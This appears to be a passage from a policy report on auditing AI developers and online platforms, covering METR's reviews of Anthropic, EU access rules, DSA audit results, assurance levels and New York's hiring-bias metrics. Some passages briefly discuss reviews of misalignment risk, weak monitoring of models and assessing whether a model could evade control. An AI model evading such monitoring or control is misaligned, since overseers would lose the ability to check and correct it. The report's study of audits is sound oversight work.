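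OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, and it removed some context about how the main model had been trained and used. But it had agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe their scope and terms, so readers know what the investigators could not examine. Legislators could give every auditor the same right with almost no risk to trade secrets.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

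METR published three assessments of Anthropic in October and November 2026, on different terms. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, and relied solely on the internal version of the company's August report. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions at the company's request.

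Jurkovic and colleagues tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. However, after seeing examples that were left out of the public version of Anthropic's report, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could warn readers of this, but readers could not judge the examples themselves.

The veto is a problem even though Anthropic did not use it. If a company can block a review, the public may see only the reviews the company could tolerate and never learn that others existed. A reviewer who knows about the veto may also write more cautiously.

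Anthropic has since offered much more access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. It explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the authority to require some redactions.

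The November assessments covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

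Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

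Outsiders can still examine part of the argument. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had been growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, or at 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models in the analysis. But outsiders can't tell how far the internal evidence supports the higher figure. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second expert might have read it differently. Letting a regulator or another auditor see the same material in confidence would therefore be valuable.

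Confidential access did give the public one useful correction. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in its private report. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

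The difference mattered because Anthropic used the factor of two as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public report alone could not have discovered how close Anthropic's own estimate was.

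### External evaluators under the EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly commits companies to outside evaluation. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Signatories undertake to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test models that could pose systemic risks. They are exempt from using outside evaluators if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one already assessed, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator without success. The second exception could matter a good deal because the field is so small.

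After release, signatories also agree to give enough outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The company chooses the evaluators and initially decides how much access is adequate. An evaluator who disagrees can complain to the European Commission's AI Office but has no right of its own to demand more access.

The Commission has a much stronger right under Article 92 of the AI Act. It can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. It may use this power to investigate systemic risks, or to assess compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient. Each request must give reasons and set a deadline, and a company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million,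 whichever is higher. Article 92 is the clearest of the provisions compared here on who decides, how quickly and with what penalty, but it depends on the Commission choosing to act and does not require regular audits.

### Researchers without a contract

Journalists and academics usually test AI systems without the company's permission. Terms of service often forbid fake accounts, automated queries and attempts to get around safeguards. A company that objects to the research can sue for breach of contract or close the researcher's account, which may end the project.

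In the United States, researchers have also feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization" or beyond what is authorised. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics planned to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fictitious employers and job seekers. A federal district court concluded that breaking the sites' terms in this way would not violate the Act. The Supreme Court took a similarly narrow view in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that people entitled to obtain information do not exceed their authorised access merely because they use it for an improper purpose.

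Since 2022, the Justice Department has also had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research. But the policy defines such research as finding and fixing security flaws, a definition that fits tests for racial bias or dangerous medical advice poorly. Neither the policy nor the court decisions stop a company from closing an account or suing for breach of contract.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two protections for researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, developers would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows rules for disclosing vulnerabilities, and under a technical one, they would promise not to suspend the researchers' accounts. To guard against malicious users who claim to be researchers, the legal protection would depend on how people had actually behaved, and universities or other trusted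 bodies could vet researchers for protected accounts. Vetting might exclude people without connections to such institutions, so the paper also proposes a way to appeal against suspensions.

Signatories to the EU code undertake not to retaliate against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which should normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. Companies that have not signed the code have not made this commitment.

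Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers who study large online platforms in the EU a legal right of access. Vetted researchers can obtain internal data through the procedure described above, and a wider group can use data that is already public. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data. The right covers only very large platforms and search engines, so it would not help someone who wanted to test an employer's hiring tool.

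A legislature could protect researchers who test hiring tools by sending pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name or sex. The law could limit the number of applications, to avoid wasting recruiters' time, and require researchers to withdraw any application before it displaces a real candidate. These tests need no weights, source code or personal data, so most of the developers' reasons for secrecy would not apply.

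## Rules for conducting an audit and stating how certain its findings are

Two competent auditors with the same access can still reach different conclusions, because one may draw a larger sample or tolerate more failures than the other. A standard of practice makes their work comparable by setting out how to choose criteria, plan the work, gather enough evidence, decide which failings count, keep records and word the opinion. Financial auditors have shared such standards for decades, but AI auditors still make most of these choices themselves. The audits of large platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) are the best evidence so far of the results.

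### What a standard of practice settles

Under Article 16(5) of the DSA, a platform that receives a report of illegal content must tell the sender, without undue delay, what it has decided and how to challenge the decision. An auditor can't test "without undue delay" until someone defines it as a number of hours or days.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which draws on its authors' own bias audits under New York's law, calls for criteria that let an auditor form an unambiguous opinion from evidence the auditor can obtain. It cites five characteristics of suitable criteria from ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on non-financial matters: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. For example, a 48-hour deadline for a platform to message users is easy to understand and apply. But it is incomplete if it ignores whether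 the message explained how to appeal, and it isn't neutral if the platform chose 48 hours because it already met that deadline.

An auditor should plan to look hardest where failures are most likely. If a platform has few moderators who read Maltese, the auditor should check more Maltese reports than their share of the total would suggest. The auditor also has to choose between testing controls and testing results. A controls test might check that an alarm goes off when a reply is overdue, while a "substantive" test measures the delay in individual cases. *A Framework for Assurance Audits* also distinguishes direct assessment, in which auditors run the tests, from indirect verification, in which they check tests the company has run. Indirect verification is cheaper where the company has a good internal audit team, but it makes rubber-stamping easier.

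Suppose the auditor checks 100 decisions and finds that 3 notices went out late. The true rate of late notices could plausibly be between about 1% and 9%. If the auditor checks 1,000 and finds 30 late, the plausible range narrows to about 2% to 4%. Whether either sample is large enough depends on materiality, which is how large a failing must be to change the auditor's opinion. With a threshold of 5%, the larger sample supports a pass, but the smaller one is inconclusive. With a threshold of 1%, the larger sample supports a fail. Percentages don't suit every duty, however. The DSA requires platforms to alert the authorities to suspected threats to life, and one missed threat could matter more than a thousand late notices.

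Auditors should record enough for someone else to repeat the work. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors set their questions, metrics and pass criteria before they see any results, so that nobody can adjust the test to fit the results. The audited company could correct factual errors in a draft, and its objections would go on the record.

Finally, the rules must settle the form of the auditor's opinion. Financial auditors can give a clean opinion, a qualified one (the accounts are sound except for a stated problem) or an adverse one, or decline to give one if they lack evidence. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification.

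### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants offer two main levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to conclude with high but not absolute confidence that, for example, the platform sent these notices without undue delay. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only that they found nothing to suggest the platform failed to do so. A limited-assurance opinion is easy to misread because an auditor who checked very little could truthfully write the same sentence.

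The word "assurance" has a different meaning in some AI research. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use "audit" for a backward-looking check on a system's results and "assurance" for a more constructive review that also covers how people built and ran the system. A law that required "AI assurance" could therefore mean either a level of confidence or a kind of review. The law would be clearer if it required "reasonable assurance" and defined the term.

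### The DSA's audit rules

Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. According to the European Commission's *Audit reports under Digital Services Act*, the first 19 services' reports were due by late August or early September 2024, a year after the DSA began to apply to them.

Delegated Regulation 2024/436 requires the auditor to reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance on each duty that applies to the service. The auditor sets criteria and a materiality threshold for each duty, and plans its tests around the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion. A conclusion can be "positive", "positive with comments" (the platform complied, but the auditor has remarks or suggests improvements) or "negative". One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If an opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend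 ways to comply.

Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* explains that the regulation requires auditors to assess how a service analysed its risks before and after it took measures against them, and to consider both the design and the execution of those measures. The reports can be long, and the one on X by the accounting firm BDO (2025) runs to 86 pages, with appendices on BDO's contract, test procedures, sampling and risk analysis.

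### Two rounds of results

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives the fullest count. KPMG is an accounting firm, so it has a commercial interest in this kind of work.

| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Any other outcome, including no overall opinion | 3 | 4 |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
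| Conclusions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

Readers learn very little from the overall opinions, because one failed duty is enough for a negative opinion. A platform with one minor failure and a platform with a dozen serious ones would both get a negative opinion. A service that fails 6% of 80 audited duties fails about five, so it would get one too. In 2025, only Stripchat, a pornography site, had a fully positive opinion, and only Snapchat had "positive with comments".

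The conclusions on individual duties are more useful. In 2025, 43% of services failed the duty in Article 16(5) to notify people of decisions promptly and tell them how to seek redress, up from 15% the year before. The share of negative conclusions on each rule for recommender systems, which choose what users see, fell from between 13% and 25% to zero.

Even these figures are not fully comparable, because auditors applied the rules differently. For example, the Commission was investigating both X and Meta's platforms. X's auditor gave an overall negative opinion because of the number of investigations, although it had reached no negative conclusion on any single duty. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram cited the same reason for giving no overall opinion. The auditors of Wikipedia and Stripchat reached one conclusion per article of the DSA, while others reached one per duty. KPMG applied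 each per-article conclusion to every duty in the article, so a single failure could count several times. That may partly explain why Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in 2024 but the highest share of any service in 2025.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement between the rounds is real. Companies did fix some problems, often midway through the audit year. But four services were new in 2025, and auditors may have changed their criteria or thresholds. KPMG found that many reports did not consistently say how the auditor had tested each duty, so readers often can't tell whether a platform improved or the test became easier.

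### Who chose the criteria, and what the audits missed

The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) found that some audit reports disclosed compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined. The Observatory, a research group at the University of Amsterdam, considered these disclosures useful, since outsiders can at least dispute a published benchmark. The delegated regulation requires platforms to give auditors their internal benchmarks. A platform can therefore influence the standard for its own audit, much as a developer in Illinois writes the framework it will have to follow. An auditor can reject a lenient benchmark but needs another to replace it.

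That is hardest for Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to children or to elections. The DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reviewed all 19 reports from the first round and found that auditors mostly checked procedure. They looked at whether the platform had a documented process, had matched each risk to a measure, and had paperwork that broadly met the DSA's formal requirements. X was the only provider to receive a negative opinion on either article.

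According to KPMG, auditors in the second round gave 32% of services a positive conclusion on the main duty to assess risks and 45% a positive conclusion with comments. They gave 5% a negative conclusion and reached no conclusion on 18%, often because of a Commission investigation. Auditors thus tended to say least about the platforms and risks that most concerned the regulator. An open investigation is a reason for caution, but the law could still require auditors to report what they had tested and found.

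As with management-system certificates, a sound process doesn't prove a good result. A complete risk register, for example, can't show whether fewer children came to harm. Kim and colleagues assess both processes and results. They acknowledge that they rely on the widely accepted premise that good processes lead to better systems, and that they don't try to prove it.

The audits can also miss what a regulator finds. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, partly because its advertising archive lacked essential data and was hard to access. X's audit report from the same season contained no negative conclusions on any of its duties, including those on advertising. The Commission's case had begun much earlier, though, so the audit and the Commission may have examined different periods.

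The audits did better on facts that can be counted. Zornetta (2026) notes in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that people have long questioned whether the figures platforms publish about themselves are complete and reliable. Auditors could compare those figures with internal records. KPMG reports that auditors found mismatches, missing categories and automated moderation with no published error rates. The share of services that failed the basic duty to publish transparency reports fell from about 31% to 22%.

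The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared audit reports on eight platforms popular with influencers on one narrow question, whether users could label their posts as commercial, and found significant variation in how auditors documented compliance. A common template doesn't make reports comparable if each auditor decides what evidence to put in it.

### The 2026 round

As of 1 December, companies had yet to publish some of the third-round documents, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), and nobody appears to have counted the opinions so far.

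The criteria on child safety have become firmer. In the 2025 round, auditors had no consistent way of testing whether platforms protected minors. The Commission published guidelines that July, and Scott and Jahangir report that most companies now compare their procedures with them. Meta says it has "fully integrated" the guidelines. The consultancy FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub had refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would drive users to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. The auditor rejected this argument. The case is good evidence that a company-paid auditor can give an unwelcome opinion twice, and it also shows that a negative opinion may not change what a company does.

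These audits will soon cover a chatbot, because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). If ChatGPT follows the first group's timetable, its first audit report would be due around the end of 2027.

### "Generally accepted auditing standards" in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly requires auditors of large frontier developers to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", without naming any. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" means the standards that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants issues for audits of financial statements. They cover how to check whether a company's accounts are accurate, but were not written for judging whether a developer has properly assessed the risk that its model will evade control.

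Several other standards could fill the gap:

- The Institute's attestation standards and ISAE 3000 cover reports on matters other than accounts, including compliance with a law.
- The US government's own auditing standards, known as the Yellow Book, cover audits of how well a programme performs.
- ISO 19011 gives guidance on auditing management systems.
- AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations of frontier AI, might count as a "best practice".

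None of them supplies the criteria, which have to come from the Act and the developer's framework. An auditor could reasonably use the attestation standards for the form of the opinion and AEF-1 for the technical test rules. But another auditor could choose a different combination, and the Act names nobody to decide which is acceptable.

The phrase may still matter because, under accounting standards, an "audit" gives reasonable assurance, while an engagement that gives only limited assurance is usually called a "review". If a developer paid for a three-week check based mostly on its own written statements, the attorney general could argue that it had not had an audit. The developer could reply that the Act does not mention levels of assurance or require the auditor to be an accountant.

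The Act is more specific about the contents of the report:

| The report must contain | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|
| Whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10 | How much non-compliance is too much |
| Any material deviations, with an explanation, the rationale and recommendations | What makes a deviation material |
| A detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the responsibility and power to implement them | What adequate controls look like |
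| The names of those involved in the audit | Whether to give their qualifications |
| Procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts | Whether heavy reliance on the developer's fees is a conflict |
| The methodology and the nature of the information reviewed | Whether to list what the auditor asked for and did not get |
| The lead auditor's signature, certifying the results | How confident the auditor is |

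Auditors should judge whether a failure is material by the harm it could cause as well as by how often the developer failed, and they should have to state the threshold they used. Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for dangerous capabilities but tests only nine of the ten it releases in a year. An auditor might fairly find substantial compliance if the untested model was a small translation model, but not if it was the most capable model the company had ever built.

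### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit of a frontier developer. The levels are partly a response to what they call abstraction errors, in which a correct finding about one part of a company is mistaken for a finding about the whole. For example, an auditor might test the flagship chatbot but miss a riskier model that staff use internally, or test the right model with filters that differ from the public version's.

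| Level | Duration | Main access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an interface, with safety filters on and off; output probabilities; written statements from the company | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
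| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; records of decisions and computing use; interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine anything; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
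| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; inspections of hardware and sites at short notice; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

Auditors at level 1 rely largely on what the company tells them, while those at level 2 base their conclusions mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves. At level 3, someone other than the company must pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues intend level 4 for situations in which no party trusts any other, such as an arms-control-style agreement on AI between the United States and China.

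They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI because evaluators can already do it. They acknowledge that it would not count as an audit in some other fields, but think it is still better evidence than a company's self-assessment. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, where mistakes would do the most harm. One possible definition of that group is companies that have, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the state of the art. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to be feasible by the middle of the year, given investment in methods and in protecting trade secrets. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be ready in 2027 at the earliest.

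Cost is another reason not to start at a higher level. Their very uncertain estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at level 1, $1 million or more at level 2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. Any company large enough for the Illinois audit rules to cover could easily afford the first two levels.

The levels are a sensible way to describe how much work an auditor did, but nobody has measured how often audits at each level reach the wrong answer. Real audits also don't fit neatly into one level. METR's autumn investigation inside Anthropic, for example, resembled level 2 in depth but covered only one question. Assigning a level to each finding would be more accurate than assigning one to the whole audit.

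### One claim at two levels

Suppose a developer says, "Before we released this model, our safeguards blocked at least 99% of requests for help with serious cyberattacks, as our framework requires."

At level 1, an auditor spends three weeks testing the released model through an interface. It sends 2,000 requests of its own, and the safeguards block 1,990, or 99.5%. It reads the company's summary of the tests done before release, which gives a figure of 99.3%. It could justify this opinion:

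> "In three weeks of testing after release, the safeguards blocked 99.5% of our requests. We found nothing to contradict the company's statement about its tests before release. We relied on the company's summary of those tests and did not examine the underlying records or any other model."

At level 2, the auditor spends four months on the same claim. It reads the test logs and the release file, interviews the staff involved and repeats a sample of the company's tests. The logs show three rounds of testing before release, with results of 98.5%, 98.7% and 99.3%. All three used the same safeguards but different sets of requests, and only the best result went into the file. Staff say that engineers strengthened the filter a week after release, which explains why the level 1 auditor found nothing wrong. The opinion would now be adverse:

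> "In our opinion, the company's statement is not supported. Two of its three rounds of testing fell below 99%, and it relied on the third when it released the model. The safeguards have since improved."

If all three rounds had exceeded 99%, the level 2 auditor could have written: "In our opinion, the company met its threshold before release, and the staff responsible followed the release procedure." The level 1 auditor could not have given a positive conclusion about what the company did, however well the model performed. Neither auditor could rule out that the company had run a fourth round of tests and deleted it from its logs.

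Both opinions about the released model are accurate. Either would satisfy a law that required only "an independent audit", so the developer would have an incentive to buy the cheaper one.

### Standards from evaluators themselves

Brundage and colleagues describe AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. It requires evaluators to disclose who they are, what they examined, how the company limited their access or their freedom to publish, and any conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Payment must not depend on the results. Evaluators must be free to choose their own methods and metrics, so a company can't hire them merely to confirm a test it has already picked.

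In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Yang, Reuel and Casper propose a standard summary to go with every evaluation. It covers who the auditors are, the evaluation's scope and methods, the access and resources the auditors had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Most of the evaluation reports the researchers studied left out important context, such as conflicts of interest or the type of access auditors had.

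An audit card would have helped readers of the DSA reports, who often could not tell how an auditor had tested compliance with a duty. But a card sets no minimum standard, so an auditor could fill it in honestly after a very poor audit. AEF-1 sets some minimum conditions, though it mostly governs the relationship between evaluator and company. Neither sets a limit on how many failures are acceptable.

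### How long a finding stays valid

Suppose an auditor tests a model in February, and the developer updates it on the first of every month. The auditor finishes in April, and the developer publishes the report at the end of May, when the tested version is already three updates out of date. If the next report appears a year later, the tested version will be 15 updates out of date before a newer finding is available.

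Some findings go out of date much faster than others. A finding that a model refuses certain requests may stop being true after the next update, or even after a change to a filter, while a finding that managers follow the release procedure could hold for a year or more, because companies change their habits more slowly than their models. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that auditors examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and incidents as they happen, and leave the fastest-changing features to automated monitoring.

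They would also attach conditions to each finding, such as the model version and safety settings, and have the finding lapse or drop to a lower level when those conditions change materially. Deciding which changes are material is difficult because there is no consensus on how much a model must change before it should be tested again. If every monthly update required three weeks of tests, evaluators would work 36 weeks a year, which would cost $3.6 million at the bottom of the estimated range for level 1. If only major releases required new tests, a series of small updates could change the model substantially without anyone checking it.

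Illinois already requires large developers to publish a new report whenever they release a "substantially modified" version of a model, and to explain in their frameworks how they decide what counts as one. The legislature could provide that audit findings about a model's behaviour lapse when such a version is released unless the auditor confirms them, while findings about the company's procedures stand until the next annual audit. The developer would still define "substantially modified", so the auditor would need to check whether several small updates together had met that definition.

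## Metrics: what is measured and what counts as a pass

Auditors who follow the same rules of conduct will still report different numbers if the law does not define what they must calculate. A law that says only "test the tool for bias" lets the auditor choose among many statistics, and the audited company can look for an auditor who prefers a flattering one. New York City's hiring law prescribes a formula, which settles some of these choices but leaves others open.

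### What a definition has to contain

A complete legal definition of a metric has seven parts. The third column shows how the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) handles each one.

| Part | Question it answers | New York City's final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What does the auditor calculate? | Each group's selection or scoring rate, divided by the highest group's rate |
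| Population | Whose results count? | People the tool assessed for a job or promotion, with no express duty to separate one job from another |
| Data source | Where do the records come from? | Past use of the tool by one or more employers, or test data if there are too few records |
| Groups | Which people does the auditor compare? | Sexes, races or ethnicities, and combinations of the two |
| Missing data | What happens to people whose group is unknown? | The auditor leaves them out and reports how many there were |
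| Uncertainty | How far could chance have moved the result? | No calculation required |
| Threshold | Which results pass? | None |

The choice of population can hide a large gap. Suppose an employer uses one tool to fill two jobs. For the first, the tool selects 100 of 200 men (50%) and 105 of 300 women (35%). For the second, it selects 30 of 300 men (10%) and 14 of 200 women (7%). The impact ratio is 0.70 for each job. But if the auditor combines the two jobs, the tool has selected 130 of 500 men and 119 of 500 women, and the ratio rises to 0.92. Both calculations follow the formula correctly, but the combined ratio is higher because more women than men applied for the job that was easier to get.

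### The impact ratio in New York's rule

The rule has two versions of the ratio. If a tool selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor compares selection rates, as in the earlier examples. If the tool gives scores, the auditor finds the share of each group that scored above the whole sample's median. This share is the group's "scoring rate", and the auditor divides it by the highest scoring rate of any group. The auditor calculates the ratios separately for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the two combined, which makes 14 groups in the rule's examples.

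The median makes audits of scoring tools easier to compare, but it may be far from the score applicants need to get an interview. A tool can therefore place similar shares of men and women above the median and still strongly favour men among the top scorers. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 260 men and 240 women score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.48 / 0.52 = 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of them are men, the selection rates are 6% for women and 14% for men, and the ratio is 0.43.

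The rule also handles small groups poorly, because its exemption depends on a group's share of the data, not its size. The cut-off is 2%, so an auditor with data on 100,000 applicants could omit a group of 1,900 people, which is large enough to give a selection rate accurate to within about two percentage points. In a small sample, the exemption may not cover groups that are far too small to give a reliable rate. In one of the rule's examples, 168 people take a "culture fit" test. Four of them are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, or 2.4% of the sample, so the auditor can't exclude them. Three of the four score above the median, so their group ties for the highest rate, which is the one every other group is compared with. If the fourth had also scored above the median, every other group's ratio would have fallen by about a quarter.

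An employer may use test data only if it has too few real records for a "statistically significant bias audit". The rule does not define this phrase, and its meaning is unclear. Statistical significance describes a difference between groups, not a set of records. A tool that treated everyone identically would never produce a significant difference, even with a million applicants. The department probably meant that the sample should be large enough to detect a difference that matters. The rule would then need to specify the smallest difference the audit must be able to detect.

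### The four-fifths rule is not part of the city's law

Many auditors apply the four-fifths rule to New York's ratios. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978 to settle how they would treat employment tests. Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the agencies wanted a practical way to decide which employers to look at first. An employer whose test had no "adverse impact" did not have to prove the test was valid, so employers had a strong incentive to stay above the four-fifths threshold.

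The agencies have always allowed exceptions to the four-fifths line. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. A larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers, or if a recruitment drive has made the applicant pool unusual. Raghavan and Kim note that federal courts have generally refused to use four-fifths as the legal test. Courts tend to ask whether chance could explain the difference, using methods such as Fisher's exact test. Even when the disparity is large, the employer can defend its practice as job-related and necessary to the business, and the applicant can respond that a less discriminatory alternative would have worked as well.

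Whether the ratio is above or below 0.8 therefore doesn't determine whether there was discrimination. New York's law requires only the ratio, not the exceptions or the later stages of argument.

On 8 December 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) voted two to one to rescind the selection standards in the Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026). The statute still imposes liability for disparate impact, meaning practices that are neutral on their face but exclude one group disproportionately. Before the vote, the National Law Review reported that the change was due to take effect in January 2027 and would not affect how other agencies use the Guidelines.

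A second vote that day may cause New York more trouble. The EEOC ended the annual EEO-1 report, in which large companies broke down their workforce by race, ethnicity and sex (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026). The city's rule defines its groups as the categories that employers are required to report on that form. Once the requirement lapses, an employer could argue that the rule no longer has any categories. The city could reply that it adopted the list as it stood in 2023. Writing the categories into the city's own rule would be safer, and other legislatures can avoid the problem by not borrowing definitions that another government can withdraw.

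### One ratio, two sample sizes

Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 24 of 100 women. The selection rates are 30% and 24%, so the impact ratio is 0.80, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. If the tool had selected one woman fewer, the ratio would have been 0.77 and the tool would have failed.

With so few people, neither result means much. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio, which is the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.53 to 1.20. The tool might select women at little more than half the rate of men, or it might favour women.

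Suppose a larger employer's tool selects 6,000 of 20,000 men and 2,500 of 10,000 women. The rates are 30% and 25%, so the ratio is 0.83 and the tool passes. But the difference between the rates is about nine standard errors. A standard error is the typical size of a chance fluctuation, and statisticians usually treat a difference of two as evidence of something other than chance. If the tool had selected women at the men's rate, it would have selected another 500 women.

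| | Smaller employer | Larger employer |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 60 of 200 (30%) | 6,000 of 20,000 (30%) |
| Women selected | 24 of 100 (24%) | 2,500 of 10,000 (25%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 95% interval for the ratio | 0.53 to 1.20 | 0.80 to 0.87 |
| Difference in standard errors | About 1 | About 9 |
| Fewer women selected than at the men's rate | 6 | 500 |

Under the four-fifths rule, the smaller employer is one applicant away from failing and the larger one passes, although the evidence of a real disparity is far stronger against the larger one. Statistical significance alone would be a poor replacement. With 100,000 applicants of each sex, selection rates of 30% and 29% would differ by almost five standard errors, yet the ratio of the rates would be 0.97. A sensible test has to consider both how large the gap is and how sure the auditor can be that it exists.

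Chance distorts impact ratios more when an audit compares many groups. If a tool gives everyone a 30% chance of selection and an audit compares 14 groups of 100 people each, chance alone would typically produce a highest observed rate of about 38% and a lowest of about 22%, so the lowest impact ratio would be about 0.6. With 10,000 people in each group, it would be about 0.95. The formula adds to the distortion by dividing by the highest group's rate, which is often inflated by chance.

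This complicates the finding by Gerchick and colleagues that 53% of New York's published audits contain at least one ratio below 0.8. Some of those ratios probably reflect real disparities, and others small numbers of applicants. In the city's own example of an audit of CV-screening software, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women. The tool selected seven of the 17 applicants in that group, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. Employers have to publish the number of applicants in each group as well as the rates, so a reader who knows some statistics can work out the confidence interval, though a rejected applicant is unlikely to do so.

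### What a statute should add

The simplest improvement is to make the auditor report the uncertainty. A statute could provide:

> "For each group and each job, the auditor shall report the number of people assessed, the number selected at the cut-off the employer used, the impact ratio and its 95% confidence interval. The auditor shall also report how far the ratio could fall if the information missing from records were as unfavourable as possible."

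The last sentence would show readers whether the missing data matter. In the city's CV-screening example, the tool selected 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, a ratio of 0.98, and the auditor left out 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. Even if those 250 were the worst possible mix of rejected women and selected men, the ratio would be about 0.81, so the missing records do not conceal a ratio below four-fifths. If 40% of the records were missing, as in the example at the start, the same calculation would show that the published ratio of 0.95 was nearly worthless.

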